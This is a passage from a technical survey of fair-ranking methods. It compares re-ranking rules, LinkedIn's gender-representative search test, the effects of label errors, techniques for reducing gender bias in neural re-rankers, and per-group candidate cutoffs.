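| | Women's places | Women's exposure | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score order | 6, 8, 9, 10 | 28% | 1.000 |
| FA\*IR | 5, 8, 9, 10 | 28% | 1.000 |
| DetGreedy | 3, 5, 8, 10 | 33% | 0.997 |
| Linear program | 1 or 2, then 5, 8, 9 | 40% | 0.988 |

The nDCG column uses the scores as the true relevance. All four lists contain the same ten people, so nDCG cannot fall far. It would fall further if the rule brought much weaker candidates from a large pool into a short list.

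The linear program has one variable for every combination of candidate and place in the ranking, so a pool of 500 candidates requires 250,000 variables. Geyik and colleagues doubted that this would be practical in a live search system, which has to return results quickly.

### When the pool runs short

If W4 is missing from the pool, DetGreedy still meets every minimum for the remaining nine people. If W3 is missing too, the first seven places stay the same, but the eighth requires a third woman and the pool has only two.

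DetGreedy's published pseudocode doesn't cover this case. Geyik and colleagues assume that every group has enough candidates, and suggest adding a fallback that takes a candidate from the next-best group. The fallback puts M6 in eighth place. If W2 is also missing, the rule fails from fifth place on, and the list becomes M1, M2, W1, M3, M4, M5, M6. The one remaining woman gets 14% of the exposure.

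A system with this fallback returns a full list without any sign of a problem, so it should also record the shortfall. Geyik and colleagues' InfeasibleIndex does this by counting the depths at which some group is below its minimum. It is 0 without W4, 1 without W3 and W4, and 3 when only W1 is left. With two groups, DetGreedy cannot fail unless one group runs out of candidates, so any count above zero here is due to a shortage in the pool.

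FA\*IR would accept the list with one woman, because the rule requires only one in the first eight places. Zehlike and colleagues guarantee that the whole list will meet the required minimum only if the pool has as many candidates from each group as the list has places. Otherwise, the top of the list meets the minimum but the bottom may not.

With two women left, the linear program can still give women 40% of the exposure. It puts them first and second in 62% of searches, and first and third in the rest. With one woman left, the problem has no solution, because even first place carries only 27% of the exposure in a list of seven.

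### Targets taken from a skewed pool

Setting the target to the group's share of the pool avoids these failures, but members missing from the pool then lower the ranks of those who remain. With two women and six men, the target becomes 25%, and DetGreedy returns M1, M2, M3, W1, M4, M5, M6, W2. This list meets the rule at every depth, yet W1 has dropped from third to fourth and W2 from fifth to eighth, only because two other women are missing. An audit that uses the same target will not detect this problem.

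Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy (2021), in *How Fair is Fairness-aware Representative Ranking and Methods for Fair Ranking*, describe this problem for job platforms. In their example, 15 people qualify for a job, ten from one group and five from another. A representative top six drawn from all 15 includes two people from the smaller group. If only two of the five have joined the platform, the ratio there is 10 to 2, and a representative top six includes only one of them. The other loses the opportunity despite being qualified and on the platform. The same happens if all five have joined but the first stage misses three.

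Saxena and colleagues propose two remedies for cases where the true proportions are known. One ranks everyone who qualifies and then removes the people who are absent. The other gives each absent person's place to the next available member of the same group. If W1 and W2 were the ones missing from the ten-candidate pool, W3 and W4 would be sixth and eighth under the first remedy, and third and fifth under the second. They say that unknown proportions have to be estimated.

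A search system can avoid part of the problem by counting the groups among all matching documents before it cuts the pool down. LinkedIn's system counted the genders of all members who matched a recruiter's search and used those proportions as the target. It applied the fairness rule both when a first ranking model chose a shortlist and when a second model ordered it, so a group could not lose its places at the intermediate cutoff. The target still left out people without a LinkedIn profile and people whose profiles didn't match the search terms.

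### LinkedIn's simulation and live test

Geyik and colleagues first compared their algorithms on simulated data. For each number of groups from two to ten, they created a million ranking tasks by drawing 100,000 random target distributions and ten sets of candidates for each distribution. Every group had 100 candidates with random scores between 0 and 1, and each algorithm produced a list of 100.

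All four algorithms met their minimums with up to three groups. With more groups, DetGreedy failed increasingly often, while the other three never did. However, DetGreedy kept the most relevance. All four came much closer to the targets than ranking by score did.

The simulation was favourable to the rules in two ways. Every group's scores came from the same distribution, so no group scored lower on average. Each group also had 100 candidates for a list of 100, so no group could run out of candidates. The simulation therefore tested whether the algorithms work as designed, but not how they handle a disparity from the first stage.

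In the live test, which ran for three weeks in 2018, DetGreedy reordered results for a random half of LinkedIn Recruiter's hundreds of thousands of users. The other half got the usual ranking.

| | Usual ranking | DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

A MinSkew of −0.259 means that the more under-represented gender had about 23% fewer places than its target. With DetGreedy, the gap was about 1%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number that got a positive reply each changed by at most 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then released the system to all Recruiter users worldwide.

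The message counts are totals, so they show that recruiters kept sending messages as before but not whether women received more of them. The loss of relevance is also easier to keep small in this setting than in most, because a search for a common job can match thousands of people, and the next qualified woman may score almost as high as the man she replaces.

### Fairness-aware entries in the TREC track

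Entries in the TREC Fair Ranking Track give a less encouraging picture. Feng, Saelid and colleagues (2020), in *University of Washington at TREC 2020 Fairness Ranking Track*, used a greedy rule on academic papers, with groups based on the authors' gender and country. At each step, the rule adds the paper $d$ with the lowest cost:

$$C(d)=w_r\,F(d)+w_g\,\text{KL}_{\text{gender}}+w_c\,\text{KL}_{\text{country}}.$$

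Here $F(d)$ is 0 for the paper with the best BM25 score and 1 for the worst. Each KL term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the group mix of the list would differ from the candidate pool's if $d$ were added. The weights add up to 1. The rule takes the pool's own mix as its target, so it has the weakness that Saxena and colleagues describe.

BM25 alone gave relevant but relatively unfair rankings. A random order was fairer on gender than any of the rule's settings, but less fair on country than most of them. Relevance dropped sharply when Feng and colleagues set its weight to zero, but all the positive weights they tried gave similar results. They rated their re-ranking entries "below par" and their retrieval entries above average compared with other teams' entries.

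*An Exploration of Learning-to-re-rank* (Chen and Fang) compared BM25 with four re-rankers for the 2022 track. The re-rankers were trained on the sum of the relevance labels and a fairness score, so fairness was part of the training rather than a rule applied afterwards. They made almost no difference. BM25 had an nDCG of 0.567 and an AWRF of 0.472, while the re-rankers had an nDCG between 0.563 and 0.566 and an AWRF that also rounded to 0.472.

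The researchers suggest that their re-rankers moved documents too little. Each one reordered the list in separate blocks of 20 or 40, so with blocks of 20 the document in place 21 could never reach the top 20. The track scored 500 places, and the first 20 carry only about a tenth of the exposure. The fairness score also covered only gender and location, whereas the track scored eight attributes together. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a rule that can use the whole pool would achieve.

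### Candidates pushed down the list

A rule that moves some candidates up has to move others down, and an average such as nDCG can hide how far. Zehlike and colleagues recorded how many places the worst-treated candidate lost:

| Data and protected group | Group's share before and after | nDCG after | Places lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending risk, African Americans (top 1,000) | 25% → 46% | 0.986 | 319 |
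| Credit rating, under 35 (top 100) | 24% → 50% | 0.991 | 30 |
| Credit rating, under 25 (top 100) | 9% → 15% | 0.998 | 7 |
| US college admission test, women (top 1,500) | 49% → 57% | 1.000 | 365 |

In the admission test data, nDCG is almost perfect, but one student fell 365 places. On a scale that goes up to 2,400, women scored about 25 points lower than men on average. Many students have nearly the same score, so a long fall down the list can correspond to a very small difference in points.

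Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2020) measure these drops by a factor $\gamma$ in *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking*. A list has underranking $\gamma$ if nobody's new place is more than $\gamma$ times their original one. In DetGreedy's list, M4 drops from fourth to sixth, the largest relative drop among the ten candidates, so $\gamma$ is 1.5.

They also prove that no algorithm can always avoid such drops. Suppose the 300 highest-scoring candidates are all men, and women must get at least 40% of every block of places. Men can then fill at most 60% of each block, so 300 men need at least 500 places. At least one man who was in the top 300 must end up in place 500 or lower, which makes $\gamma$ at least 1.67. If each group $l$ has a minimum share $\beta_l$ and a maximum share $\alpha_l$, there are always rankings for which

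$$\gamma \ge \frac{1}{\min\left\{\alpha_{\min},\; 1-\sum_{l\ne l^*}\beta_l\right\}},$$

where $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest of the maximum shares and $l^*$ is the group with the lowest minimum.

Maximum shares can push high-scoring members of small groups down the ranking. If a group's target of 10% is also its maximum, $\gamma$ can reach 10. Under the LinkedIn rule, a group with that target cannot have a second member before place 11, even if its members have the two best scores. A designer who only wants to prevent under-representation can drop the maximums and set minimums that add up to less than 100%, which lowers the bound.

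Gorantla and colleagues' algorithm comes close to the bound. It spreads out the original order to leave gaps at regular intervals, then fills each gap with the next candidate down the list whose group needs a place or can still take one. Because the algorithm starts by limiting how far anyone moves, the fairness step cannot push one person down indefinitely.

On the credit and reoffending data, the new algorithm gave the protected groups about the same representation as an exact optimisation method by Celis and colleagues, with smaller drops. FA\*IR's drops were similar or smaller, but it gave the protected groups fewer places. The new algorithm took 1.8 seconds for a list of 1,000, compared with 3.5 for FA\*IR and 301 for the exact method.

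Gorantla and colleagues call the original order the "true ranking", but acknowledge that people may dispute what the true ranking is, or that there may not be one. If the re-ranker's scores are biased against women, a man who falls from fourth to sixth may only be losing an unfair advantage. Large drops are therefore worth checking against better evidence of relevance before anyone treats them as harmful.

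### Missing and wrong group labels

All these rules depend on the group labels, and two wrong labels are enough to cause harm. Suppose the system labels W1 as a man and M5 as a woman. DetGreedy then returns M1, M2, M5, M3, W2, M4, W1, W3, M6, W4. According to the system's labels, women still hold places 3, 5, 8 and 10 and get 33% of the exposure, but they actually get 29%. W1, the highest-scoring woman, is now seventh, one place lower than she would be without a fairness rule.

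Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, combined the fair-ranking algorithm DetConstSort with five methods of inferring demographic attributes, using error rates from real datasets. In simulations and case studies, inference errors could cancel the algorithm's fairness guarantees in ways that were hard to predict, and they often harmed vulnerable groups. In data on equestrians, for example, Hispanic men were not at a disadvantage in the ordinary ranking but were after DetConstSort reordered it.

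Olulana, Cachel and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden or Inferred*, compared DetConstSort with DELTR, a ranking model that includes fairness in its training. They used data on law students, basketball players, criminal defendants and marathon runners, and randomly flipped between 0% and 100% of the gender labels. They measured fairness with the true labels, mainly by dividing the disadvantaged group's average exposure by the other group's.

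Both approaches became less fair as label errors increased from zero, but re-ranking usually changed less. When up to about 15% to 20% of the labels were wrong, the fairness methods still gave more equal exposure than a model with no fairness component. The researchers are more cautious and recommend inferred labels over ignoring gender only when the error rate is no higher than about 10%.

Part of the apparent robustness comes from the experiment's design, in which DetConstSort took its target from the inferred labels. In the basketball data, 22% of players are women. If every label is wrong, the algorithm counts 78% of players as women and reserves 78% of the places for them, but these players are all men. The resulting list is identical to the one produced with perfect labels. Fairness therefore gets worse as errors increase from zero and recovers as they approach 100%, which makes re-ranking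 look better than it should at error rates that no sensible system would accept.

Two errors can also cancel out. A ranking model that used gender as an input raised the scores of women whom the system had mislabelled as men. DetConstSort offset this because it used the same wrong labels, and exposure stayed nearly constant in all four datasets.

How a system treats missing labels can matter more than the accuracy of the labels it has. Olulana and colleagues tested three services that guess gender from names. When a service could not identify someone's gender, they counted that person as a member of the disadvantaged group. Namsor failed to identify 60% of the basketball players but made no mistakes on the rest. Most of the unidentified players were men, and counting them as women made 47% of all the final labels wrong. About two thirds of the players the algorithm counted as women were men.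 Gender API made some mistakes but identified almost everyone, and only about 5% of its final labels were wrong.

Feng and colleagues had the same problem with academic authors. They could not identify the gender of 22% or the country of 40%, so they assigned the missing labels at random, in the proportions of the whole collection. This keeps the totals plausible but makes individual labels unreliable. If 75% of authors are men, a gender label assigned this way is right only about 62% of the time.

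The two studies of DetConstSort agree that wrong labels make it less fair, and that a group can end up worse off than its members should be. They differ mainly in what they compare it with. Olulana and colleagues found it more robust than fairness-aware training, which doesn't mean it is safe to use with inferred labels. Ghosh and colleagues found that it was sometimes worse than ordinary ranking.

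Olulana and colleagues' main test introduced errors by flipping the same share of labels in each of two groups, whereas Ghosh and colleagues used the error patterns of real inference methods, which can fail more often for some groups than for others. Ghosh and colleagues' finding is more relevant to a system that has to guess ethnicity, alone or together with gender.

LinkedIn's system also relied on inferred gender, so its figure of 95% for representative searches is only as reliable as those inferences. A rule will normally appear to succeed when it is checked with the same labels used to apply it. Testing whether it really succeeded requires measuring exposure on a sample of people who have stated their own gender or ethnicity, and comparing the error rates for each group.

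## Changing how the re-ranker scores documents

The methods below change the re-ranker's scores so that they depend less on gender, whereas a fairness rule leaves the scores alone and rearranges the list afterwards. They were developed on MS MARCO passages, with word lists to decide which passages are gendered. Many of the tests use 215 questions that Rekabsaz and colleagues chose because biased answers could reinforce stereotypes about careers, health, politics and similar subjects. For "how important is a governor?", an ordinary BERT re-ranker ranked a passage that calls the governor "he" second, while the modified model from Rekabsaz and colleagues ranked it eighth.

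### Early methods, 2021 to 2023

That model, AdvBert, uses adversarial training. An encoder turns the query and passage into a list of numbers, and one component calculates the relevance score from it. Another component, the adversary, uses the same numbers to predict whether the text is gendered. Training improves the adversary's predictions and at the same time changes the encoder so that they fail. If $\theta$ stands for the encoder's parameters and $\eta$ for the size of each training step, the update is

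$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{rel}}}{\partial\theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\theta}\right),$$

where $L_{\text{rel}}$ is the ranking loss and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's error. The minus sign in front of $\lambda$ pushes the encoder towards a higher adversary error, so the encoder gradually loses the information that reveals gender.

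About 79% of the training examples were neutral, and the adversary learned to detect gender only when the researchers gave it equal numbers of gendered and neutral examples. They also tried deleting gendered words from the queries and passages, but this did not make the rankings fairer.

*Mitigating Bias in Search Results Through Contextual Document Reranking and Neutrality Regularization* (2022) replaces the adversary with a penalty. Its model, CODER, scores a large set of candidates for a query together and trains the query encoder with a loss of the form

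$$L = L_{\text{list}} + \lambda_r L_{\text{neutral}}.$$

The first term rewards a good order for the whole list, and the second grows when passages with high scores are far from neutral.

Researchers can also change only the training examples. A re-ranker learns from relevant passages and from irrelevant ones, called negatives, which are usually drawn at random from BM25's results. In *A Light-weight Strategy for Restraining Gender Biases in Neural Rankers* (2022), Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues instead filled a share $\lambda$ of the negatives with the most gendered passages among BM25's candidates and chose the rest at random. With 20 negatives per query and $\lambda = 0.6$, 12 are the most gendered passages and eight are random. The model then learns to treat gendered wording as a sign of irrelevance. Relevance on the standard test set fell significantly only when $\lambda$ was above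 0.6.

The method of Heuss, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking*, needs no retraining. It changes each score in proportion to how unsure the model is about it. If a passage has a score $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the new score is

$$\tilde\mu = \begin{cases}\mu + \alpha\sigma & \text{if the passage is neutral,}\\ \mu - \alpha\sigma & \text{if it is gendered.}\end{cases}$$

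A neutral passage overtakes a gendered one when the gap between their scores is smaller than $\alpha$ times the sum of their standard deviations. With $\alpha = 1$, a neutral passage at 0.74 ± 0.03 would overtake a gendered one at 0.80 ± 0.05, because the gap of 0.06 is less than 0.08. Further limits stop neutral passages from overtaking one another, and do the same for gendered ones. (The published pseudocode has the minimum and maximum in these limits the wrong way round, but the equations in the text are right.)

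Most re-rankers output a score without a standard deviation. Heuss and colleagues estimate one by randomly varying the last layer's weights, within a range that fits the trained model, and measuring how much the score changes.

When the researchers allowed nDCG for the top 100 to drop from 0.32 to 0.31, their neutrality score for the top ten rose from 0.858 to 0.938. FA\*IR, adapted to the same task, reached 0.898 with the same drop in nDCG. Letting nDCG fall further to 0.30 raised the researchers' score to 0.970, but this took $\alpha = 7$. At seven standard deviations, the model's uncertainty is hardly a limit, and the researchers recommend staying below about four. Giving every passage the same average $\sigma$ made little difference in the top ten, so much of the gain there seems to come from giving neutral passages a bonus, regardless of the model's uncertainty.

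### The Backpack ranker

In most language models, information about gender is mixed up with everything else the model has learned about a word. A Backpack model keeps some of it apart. It stores several "sense vectors" for each word, which stay the same in every context, and represents a text as a weighted sum of them. Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, built a re-ranker that can turn down the senses most closely tied to gender:

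1. For each sense, compare the vectors of opposite words such as "he" and "she", and average the similarity over many such pairs. The more negative the average, the more strongly that sense separates the genders.
2. Multiply the two most gender-sensitive senses by a control weight $\lambda$, and leave the others as they are.
3. Add up the vectors and pass the result to a small network that outputs the relevance score.

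The representation at position $i$ becomes

$$\tilde o_i = \sum_{j}\sum_{\ell} M(\ell)\,\alpha_{\ell ij}\,C(x_j)_\ell,$$

where $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of word $x_j$, $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ is the weight it gets in this context, and $M(\ell)$ is $\lambda$ for the two gendered senses and 1 for the rest.

With $\lambda = 1$ the model is unchanged. Because $\lambda$ is not used in training, an operator could set it separately for each query, for example to 1 for "ovarian cancer" and 0.5 for "how to become CEO".

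The researchers re-ranked BM25 results and measured the male lean on the 1,765 gender-neutral questions from the 2020 study. Measured by word counts, Rank Bias in the top ten was 0.062 for BM25 and 0.064 for the unmodified Backpack ranker. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 reduced it to 0.053, 15% below BM25. On the measure that only checks whether a passage contains a gendered word, it fell to 0.039, compared with 0.048 for BM25. Relevance fell only slightly, with nDCG dropping from 0.402 to 0.395, still far above BM25's 0.241.

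However, the relevance scores come from a general set of about 6,800 queries, so they don't show how the change affected relevance on the questions used to measure bias. Afzali and colleagues also trained an ordinary GPT-2 re-ranker of the same size but published only its relevance scores, so it isn't clear whether a Backpack model starts out less biased than a standard one. The method depends on the Backpack design, so it can't be added to an existing re-ranker such as Rank1.

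### Fairness terms in pairwise losses

A pairwise loss compares a relevant passage $d^+$ with an irrelevant one $d^-$ and pushes their scores apart until the gap reaches a margin $m$. Seyedsalehi, Zihayat and Bagheri, in *A Regularization Framework for Gender Bias Mitigation in Dense Neural Rankers*, add a bias term $\Psi$ to each score $s$. For one pair, the loss is

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; m - [s(d^+) + \lambda\Psi(d^+)] + [s(d^-) + \lambda\Psi(d^-)]\bigr).$$

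Adding to a biased passage's score penalises it because the addition applies only during training. A biased relevant passage appears to score high enough already, so training raises its real score less. A biased irrelevant passage appears to score too high, so training pushes its real score down further. With $m = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\Psi = 1$ for biased passages, the required gap between the real scores shrinks to 0.5 if only the relevant passage is biased and grows to 1.5 if only the irrelevant one is.

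The paper defines $\Psi$ as 1 for a passage with only female words, −1 for one with only male words and 0 otherwise. As written, this definition demotes female passages and promotes male ones. The code may use the opposite sign or the absolute value, so anyone reusing the method should check it.

An alternative version rewards neutral passages instead, by subtracting $\lambda$ times their neutrality from the score. Seyedsalehi and colleagues applied penalties and rewards to relevant passages, irrelevant passages or both, which gives six variants. They measured relevance with mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage. Penalising only the biased relevant passages gave the best compromise. With a small BERT model, it changed the top-ten results as follows:

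- On the 215 sensitive questions, MRR rose by 11%, ARaB by word counts fell by 60%, and NFaiRR rose by 8%.
- On the 1,765 neutral questions, MRR rose by 1%, ARaB fell by 64%, and NFaiRR rose by 9%.

Rewarding neutral irrelevant passages cut the bias by 97% on the 215 questions, but MRR fell by 16% on those questions and by 28% on the larger set.

Some of the reported reductions overstate the improvement. With another model, ELECTRA, rewarding both kinds of passage reduced ARaB by 136%. A reduction of more than 100% means that the bias changed direction, here from 0.13 one way to about 0.05 the other.

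The penalty's effect also depends on the loss function. When the researchers added the same penalty on relevant passages to a pointwise loss, which scores each passage separately, NFaiRR rose by only 0.6% and MRR fell by 9%. They expect problems with listwise losses too, because adjustments to biased and neutral passages in the same list can cancel each other out. CODER may avoid this by keeping its penalty in a separate term.

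### Training loss in place of gender labels

All these methods depend on identifying which words or passages are gendered. *Self-Paced Fair Ranking with Loss as a Proxy for Bias*, a 2026 conference paper, uses the loss on each training example instead. In MS MARCO, queries about men tend to match their relevant passages more closely than queries about women do. According to the paper, examples with a high loss are therefore more likely to be biased, although many are simply difficult.

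The method gives these examples less weight at the start of training. It rescales the losses in each batch so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. An example $x$ with rescaled loss $\hat\ell(x)$ then gets the weight

$$w_t(x) = 1 - \lambda_t\,\hat\ell(x), \qquad \lambda_t = \lambda_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right),$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the total number of steps. When $\lambda_t$ is 0.5, the hardest example in a batch counts half as much as the easiest. By the end of training, all examples count equally.

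The paper also presents an unsound proof that the gap between the average losses on female and male examples can never grow during training. The proof's central equation makes the change in the gap proportional to $\lambda_t$, which would mean that ordinary training, where $\lambda_t$ is zero, has no first-order effect on the gap. The weights also reduce the influence of whichever group has the higher losses, which would tend to slow the model's progress on that group.

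The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments, which compared it with five earlier methods. On the 215 questions, it had the highest MRR, 0.208, and its results leaned male much less than those of the model trained on biased negatives, with an ARaB of 0.008 against 0.094 by word counts. But that model's results were more neutral, with an NFaiRR of 0.909 against 0.880 on these questions and 0.820 against 0.779 on the larger set.

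CODER had the best NFaiRR in this comparison on the 215 questions, at 0.965, but its MRR was 0.0014, so it almost never ranked a relevant passage near the top. This version was probably faulty, because Heuss and colleagues measured an nDCG of 0.24 to 0.25 for CODER's top ten results in their tests. Its high NFaiRR shows that a re-ranker can score very well on this measure of fairness even when it doesn't work.

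### Comparison with the first stage

If a modified re-ranker is less biased than the original, it may only have undone bias that the original added. To correct inherited bias, it has to end up less biased than the first-stage ranking. Rekabsaz and colleagues published a BM25 score that makes this comparison possible. In the table, the 2021 rows are theirs and the 2022 rows are from Bigdeli and colleagues. Both tests used the 215 questions, the four-layer BERT-Mini model and NFaiRR for the top ten:

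| Test | Ranking | MRR | NFaiRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | BM25 | 0.107 | 0.786 |
| 2021 | BERT-Mini, unmodified | 0.216 | 0.854 |
| 2021 | AdvBert, balanced setting | 0.215 | 0.900 |
| 2021 | AdvBert, fairest setting | 0.160 | 0.931 |
| 2021 | BM25's top 200 in random order | – | 0.948 |
| 2022 | BERT-Mini, unmodified | 0.205 | 0.874 |
| 2022 | AdvBert | 0.152 | 0.941 |
| 2022 | Biased negatives | 0.200 | 0.968 |

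AdvBert's results were more neutral than BM25's, so it did correct some inherited bias, but the unmodified BERT model's results were also more neutral than BM25's. The BERT result doesn't contradict the 2020 finding that BERT increased the male lean, because NFaiRR measures how gendered the passages are, not which gender they favour. The questions and models also differed.

The balanced setting gives the more convincing result because it closed about half of the neutrality gap between BERT-Mini and a random order without losing relevance. The fairest setting closed about 80% of the gap, but MRR fell by a quarter. Since a random order scores 0.948 for neutrality, some of the fairest setting's extra neutrality may come from ranking less accurately.

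Bigdeli and colleagues did not score BM25. But AdvBert's NFaiRR differs by only 0.01 between the two tests, so the model trained on biased negatives almost certainly beat BM25 too.

The high score for a random order also shows that BM25's top 200 contained plenty of neutral passages. The bias was in the order, not in the choice of candidates, so these results don't cover pools that lack the documents needed for a fair ranking.

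The table leaves out the other studies because their scores aren't comparable with the ones in it. Heuss and colleagues calculate NFaiRR with different position weights. Seyedsalehi and colleagues report an NFaiRR of 0.81 and an ARaB of 0.17 for their unmodified BERT-Mini, while Bigdeli and colleagues report 0.874 and 0.030 for a model of the same name on the same questions. These differences are too large to use a BM25 score from one study as the baseline for another.

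Of these models, only the Backpack ranker has a BM25 score for male lean from the same test, and its lean ended below BM25's. The others can be compared only roughly. In the 2020 study, BERT-Base's lean in the top five was 43% higher than BM25's, so a method would have to cut such a lean by 30% to get back to BM25's level. On the 1,765 questions, training with biased negatives cut BERT-Base's ARaB by 25% by word counts and by 10% when counting passages with any gendered word, which would not be enough. The penalty on biased relevant passages cut BERT-Mini's ARaB by about 65% on both measures, which would be enough if BERT-Mini had amplified the lean as much as BERT-Base did.

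### Fairness instructions in prompts

If the re-ranker is a large language model, the operator can also add a fairness instruction to its prompt. FACTER, a method for recommender systems by Fayyazi and colleagues, combines a statistical threshold for unfair output with automatic prompt repairs. In the original method, the model writes the titles of the items it recommends. *Reproducing FACTER* (2026) adds a re-ranking test, in which the model orders a fixed list of candidates and the researchers score the top ten.

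Every list contains the relevant items, plus others drawn at random from those the user has not seen. This separates the effect of the prompt from the quality of retrieval, but it also removes inherited bias, because no relevant item is missing and no retriever chose the others. An instruction that works in this test might still fail on a pool skewed by a retriever.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, adding the word "female" to the prompt was enough to shift exposure towards women. The word was not a fairness instruction, but its effect shows how easily such an instruction could overshoot. A reasonable test would re-rank the same saved pools with the usual prompt, with the fairness instruction, and with an unrelated instruction of similar length, to show how much any rewording changes the ranking. Each group's share of exposure would then show whether the fairness instruction moved the group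 closer to its target or past it.

### Applying the results to other groups

Making results less gendered does not necessarily give men and women equal exposure. With BERT-Base on the 215 questions, biased negatives raised NFaiRR from 0.878 to 0.955, but the male lean, measured by whether passages contain any gendered word, stayed at 0.016. The method could even harm searches for people. Nearly every biography contains "he" or "she", so a model that treats such words as a sign of irrelevance would rank biographies of both women and men lower.

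Neutrality is not a sensible aim for region, because an article about an Indonesian boat has to mention Indonesia. The aim should be for such articles to get their target share of exposure. Samuel and colleagues attribute differences in AWRF partly to re-rankers' failure to find alternative relevant documents about other groups. Hiding the group from the scoring model does not help it find those documents.

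Word lists are also tied to one language. *Bias-Mitigating News Search with BiasRank* points out that "nurse" is neutral in English, while the German "Krankenschwester" refers only to women. A list of pronouns and words like "woman" would miss the German word. Ethnicity and disability have no short list of reliable words in any language, and the clues can be indirect, like the languages listed on the Singapore résumés. Seyedsalehi and colleagues limit their conclusions to binary gender in English.

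Some of the methods would adapt more easily than others:

| Method | What it would need for another group |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Group labels for the training examples |
| Backpack control weight | Pairs of opposite words, like "he" and "she" |
| Weighting by training loss | Higher losses on examples about the disadvantaged group |
| Uncertainty-based changes | Group labels for the candidates |

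The uncertainty-based method is probably the easiest to adapt, since it works with an existing re-ranker and can use a different $\alpha$ for each group. But Heuss and colleagues acknowledge that it may do little when the model strongly favours biased documents. If the re-ranker confidently scores one region's articles far below another's, small changes to the scores will not close the gap.

Whichever method a team uses, it can check the new scores by comparing documents that are identical except for their gendered wording, as Chen and colleagues did. This is more direct than counting words, and it works for any attribute that allows matched versions. The test is worth repeating on the re-ranker in use, because most of the evidence here comes from small models. BERT-Mini has four layers and the Backpack ranker has 170 million parameters, while many current re-rankers have billions of parameters.

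## Widening the candidate pool

If the pool has too few relevant documents from a group, the simplest remedy is a larger pool, but the re-ranker has to score every extra candidate. At the speeds Yan and colleagues measured, re-ranking 500 candidates would take 2.6 to 9.3 seconds per query. Jänich cites work by Macdonald and colleagues, who found that the smallest sufficient pool depends on what the searcher needs and how one measures success.

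Most of the extra re-ranking in a wider pool also goes to documents from outside the under-represented group. Suppose one in 50 of BM25's results comes from that group, and about a third of those are relevant. A pool of 500 then has ten of the group's documents, about three of them relevant. Doubling the pool adds about three more relevant ones, but the re-ranker has to score 490 new documents from other groups. Adding only the group's next ten documents would bring in the same three relevant ones with a fiftieth of the extra scoring.

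### A separate cutoff for each group

*Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang and Joachims, 2022) gives each group its own cutoff. The method was inspired by the Rooney rule, which requires American football teams to interview minority candidates for senior jobs. Like the rule, it guarantees consideration but leaves the final choice open.

Let $U_g(t)$ be the average number of relevant documents among group $g$'s $t$ highest-scoring ones, taken over all queries. The operator sets a target $U_g^{*}$, and the method looks for the smallest cutoff that meets it. It estimates relevance from clicks in past searches. People rarely look far down a list, so if only one user in ten sees a certain position, a click there counts as ten. A cap $\lambda$ limits how much any one click can count. With $m$ past searches and an estimate $\hat U_g(t)$, the lower confidence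 bound is

$$\hat U_g^{-}(t,\alpha) = \hat U_g(t) - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\alpha)}{m}} - \frac{7t\lambda\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(m-1)},$$

where $V$ is the variance between searches and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance that the true value is below the bound.

The method checks every cutoff below a maximum, $t_{\max}$, and each check is another chance to be wrong. Wang and Joachims offer two ways to deal with this:

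- The union rule divides $\alpha$ by the number of cutoffs it checks, then takes the smallest cutoff whose stricter bound meets the target.
- The monotone rule leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, but takes a cutoff only if its bound and the bounds for all the larger cutoffs meet the target.

If no cutoff qualifies, both rules use $t_{\max}$.

The monotone rule works because $U_g(t)$ never decreases as the cutoff rises. Let $t^{*}$ be the smallest cutoff whose true value meets the target. If the rule picks a smaller cutoff, the bound at $t^{*}-1$ must have met the target even though the true value there is too low. This is an error in one particular bound, so its probability is at most $\alpha$.

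For each group, both rules therefore meet the target with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. This holds even if the first-stage scores are biased against the group, because worse scores lead to a higher cutoff. But the target is an average over queries, so the pool for a given query may still contain none of the group's relevant documents. The guarantee also applies to each group separately, so with two groups and $\alpha = 0.1$, the chance that both groups meet their targets could be as low as 80%.

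The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The group's top $t_{\max}$ documents must contain enough relevant ones on average, or even the maximum cutoff will miss the target. Each of these documents must have had some chance of being seen in past searches. The operator must know the group labels and how likely users were to see each position, and future queries must resemble past ones.

Wang and Joachims tested the rules on a Microsoft dataset of 30,000 web queries. They grouped pages by clicks rather than demographics. Pages with no recorded clicks formed the disadvantaged group, with an average of 14.0 relevant pages per query, and all other pages formed the advantaged group, with 6.2. The target was 25% recall for both groups, or about 3.5 and 1.5 relevant pages. They trained a simple relevance model on 1% of the queries, simulated clicks on 69% and tested the cutoffs on the rest, with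 at most 50 pages per group.

Only the two rules consistently selected enough relevant pages from both groups. Using the click estimate without a safety margin usually worked and gave similar or smaller pools, but it failed more often for the disadvantaged group, especially with little data. When the researchers replaced some of that group's relevance scores with noise, the two rules still met the target by selecting more of its pages.

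The monotone rule always gave smaller pools than the union rule because the last term in the formula subtracts less under it. With the experiment's settings of 100,000 searches, $\lambda = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, that term at a cutoff of 40 subtracts 0.28 relevant pages under the monotone rule and 0.64 under the union rule. With 10,000 searches, the monotone rule would subtract 2.8, most of the disadvantaged group's target. A system with little click data will therefore end up with large pools. Wang and Joachims see an advantage in this, because large pools slow down re-ranking, which gives the operator a reason to collect better data on neglected groups.

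The simulated clicks followed exactly the model that the method uses to correct for position. Real clicks won't fit it as well, so the guarantee may be weaker in practice.

### Following links between similar documents

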